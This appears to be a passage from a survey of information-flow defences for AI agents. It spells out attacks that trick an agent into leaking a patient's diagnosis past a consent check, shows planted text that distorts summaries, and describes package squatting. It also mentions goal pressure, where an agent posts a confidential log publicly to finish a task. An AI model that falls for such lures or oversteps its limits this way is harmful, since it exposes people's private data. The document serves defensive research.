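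The definition also ignores how hard a secret is to work out. Suppose the policy lets a program release the hash of a password. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that the definition then also allows the program to publish the password itself whenever no other password has the same hash. In principle the hash already identifies the password, although an attacker might never recover it.

Delimited release would suit agent tasks where someone can specify in advance what a reply may depend on. Dongol's Meeting Reply agent, which sends Alice's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, fails robust declassification because a stranger triggers the release. If Alice marks the calendar as an escape hatch, the agent satisfies delimited release, but it would violate delimited release if it added a private reset code to its reply. If she marked only her free hours, the agent would have to give the same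 reply for any two calendars with the same free hours, so it could not mention that one of her appointments is at a clinic.

The Project X summary is much harder to handle this way, because nobody can easily write "a fair account of the project's progress" as an expression that a program could evaluate on two different mailboxes.

### Mistakes in a trusted context

An agent can send a secret to the wrong person even when there is no attacker. Suppose the user asks it to send a tax return to Sam, and the address book lists two Sams, an accountant and a former colleague. The agent has read only trusted data, so its context is (T,H). If it picks the colleague, the "either" rule allows the email. The email also passes the four-run test, because no attacker's text affected the result.

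Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models misinterpret requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted, and that this can cause harm similar to that of an attack. Kim and colleagues add goal pressure, in which a model oversteps its limits to get a task done. For instance, an agent that can't fix a bug might post a confidential log on a public help site to get an answer.

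A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has built into a model. The labels don't reveal this kind of attack, because these systems assume that the model is trustworthy.

FLOWSH can guard against all of these if the user removes (T,H) from the labels that may reach any website. The agent then needs approval to send a secret to any outside recipient, and Kim and colleagues expect the agent to complete fewer tasks when nobody is available to approve.

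The extra requests would all come from (T,H) contexts, where "either" requires none. An assistant that mostly handles a company's internal files could therefore go from almost no requests to one for every outside message. The user would also have to notice that a request names the wrong Sam.

A compromise is to keep (T,H) for a few chosen destinations, such as the accountant's website, and remove it for all others. This would stop the agent from sending the tax return to an unexpected site, but not from sending the wrong file to the accountant.

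### When the attacker sends the request

The examples so far assume the user's request can be trusted. This assumption fails if an agent also takes requests from other people. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) study an agent that holds someone's private data while an outsider tries to persuade it to disclose the data.

In their running example, Jane's agent knows about Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants the details. The agent has a defensive prompt from earlier research, which tells it to follow a strict procedure whenever somebody requests information. It must check the sender's identity, ask Mark for consent, and wait for a reply from Mark's own account. Shim and colleagues found three ways around this:

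- **Collaborative Workspace Lure:** Emily shares a page with a blank section for Jane's notes on Mark and asks the agent to fill it in.
- **Semantic Obfuscation:** Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete those that don't match its records. The statements that remain are true.
- **Channel Decoupling:** Emily's email tells the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks it to write down the details.

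The agent often fails to recognise these as requests for information, so it doesn't start the consent procedure. In the Channel Decoupling attack, it may start the procedure for the email and still fill in the page. Shim and colleagues say that none of the attacks uses prompt injection, although the instructions on the shared page come close to it.

They also built a defence called FLOWSEAL. It labels each sensitive record with its owner, tracks which records the agent has read, and intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If the owner has not approved the recipient, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns "safe" or "blocked". Emily can't write to this model directly, but she can influence the text it checks.

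The experiment used 105 scenarios with three runs each, and the agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the percentage of sensitive items that leaked:

| Attack | Consent prompt | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| fake consent message in the owner's name (an earlier attack) | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Collaborative Workspace Lure | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Semantic Obfuscation | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Channel Decoupling | 43.8 | 2.2 |

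In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, Semantic Obfuscation obtained 34.7% of the items from an agent with a different model-based defence, and none from an agent with FLOWSEAL.

FLOWSEAL did not make the agent much worse at harmless tasks. The agent completed 72.4% of them, compared with 44.7% for the consent prompt and 75.9% for the best of the other defences. But FLOWSEAL interfered with legitimate sharing. When the owner was willing to consent and sharing was correct, the agent shared only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences. The agent also asked for consent less often.

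Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly answers "safe". The guarantee therefore depends on a language model's judgement. They tested how much by replacing the model's answers with a fixed one, and in this test labels alone gave no usable compromise between security and usefulness. When the answer was always "safe", the Collaborative Workspace Lure obtained 24.9% of the items. When it was always "blocked", the agent completed no harmless tasks, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the owners ignored requests for consent.

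The measured leakage was 1.3% even when every answer was "blocked". Either some data left through a route the check doesn't cover, or the model that judged the runs made a few mistakes.

The problem in these attacks is the practice of labelling requests as trusted by default, not the definition of robust declassification. Myers and colleagues observe that the attacker may be an ordinary user of the program, in which case robustness means that users can't cause an unintended release by supplying unexpected input. If the application labels Emily's message T, an agent that has also read the diagnosis is in a (T,H) context, and "either" lets it write to Emily's page. If the label is U, the context is (U,H) and the rule blocks the call. The rule would also block an honest request that Mark would have approved, so somebody still has to ask Mark.

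FIDES runs its policy checks outside the language model. Shim and colleagues, who did not test FIDES, are therefore mistaken when they argue that it would be vulnerable because the model enforces its policies. If Emily's message arrived as an untrusted email and the main model read it, FIDES would stop the agent from writing the diagnosis on a page that Emily can see, as long as the diagnosis had the right reader list.

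Semantic Obfuscation needs particular care because a request to delete a line contains no private text. An application has to treat a deletion from a shared page as a message to everyone who can see the page. In the FIDES experiments, deleting a file required only a trusted decision. A similar check would therefore not help if the application had wrongly labelled Emily's request as trusted.

### Distorted text for an authorised reader

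Suppose the manager was copied on all the Project X emails and may therefore read everything in the summary. A contractor who has missed a deadline plants an instruction for the quarantined model to report that the work is on schedule. The manager receives a false summary, but no unauthorised person has seen anything and the contractor has learned nothing. The agent has not violated any confidentiality rule, including robust declassification.

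In one of AgentDojo's travel tasks, planted text makes the agent call a place "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit". Costa and colleagues call this a text-to-text attack. They did not count such cases as successful attacks because the planted text did not change the agent's tool calls or leak private data.

They answer that the distorted text keeps its untrusted label, so an application can warn the user about it or hide it. This could work within the agent's own interface, but an ordinary email to the manager has no place for the label. A policy that allowed only trusted text in messages would prevent the distortion but would also rule out any summary of emails from outsiders.

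The 2026 definition by Kanniwadi and Myers covers some of these cases because it also protects a program's trusted outputs. If the summary counts as a trusted output, an agent that lets the contractor change it fails the test. The developer can make the agent pass by labelling the summary untrusted, but the manager then has to decide whether to believe it.

Distorted text can also lead to a leak later. A summary might include the false claim that the finance department needs the payroll file sent to a new address. If the manager believes this and sends the file without using the agent, a check on the agent's calls can't prevent the leak.

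### Wrong labels

All the label checks in these systems depend on the labels being correct. FLOWSH's single label for GitHub, for example, covers both a company's own projects and bug reports from strangers. If the user labels GitHub trusted, an agent can read a malicious bug report and then a trusted private file, and its context will still be (T,H). The "either" rule then lets it send the file anywhere. If the user labels GitHub untrusted, reading even the company's own code makes the context untrusted, and the agent needs more approvals.

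For Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues labelled websites (U,L), except package repositories, which they labelled (T,L). This is convenient for programming, but anyone can publish software on many public repositories. Suppose a model invents a plausible package name that an attacker has already registered. Downloading the package leaves the context trusted. If the package then opens a trusted private file, the command's label becomes (T,H), and "either" allows it to send the file to the attacker. This would violate robust declassification, but the labels would not show it.

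Destinations have the same problem. A user might list GitHub as an authorised reader of some confidential code so that the agent can store it in a private repository. The agent could then also publish the code in a public repository.

Kim and colleagues suggest two ways to make the labels more precise. FLOWSH could look at the login credentials that come with a request, since these determine which private data the request can reach and what it can change. Trusted websites could also supply a separate label for each response.

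Some labelling errors only make a system stricter than necessary. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. The agent might then ask for approval to send the email to a person who has already seen it. It is more dangerous to relabel a document as trusted because an automatic filter found no planted instructions, since the system then treats any attack the filter misses as trusted text. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that it could weaken the guarantee.

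FLOWSEAL protects only the records on its list of sensitive data, so it would not protect a diagnosis missing from that list. Even if every label is correct, an observer may still learn something from which calls an agent makes or when it makes them.
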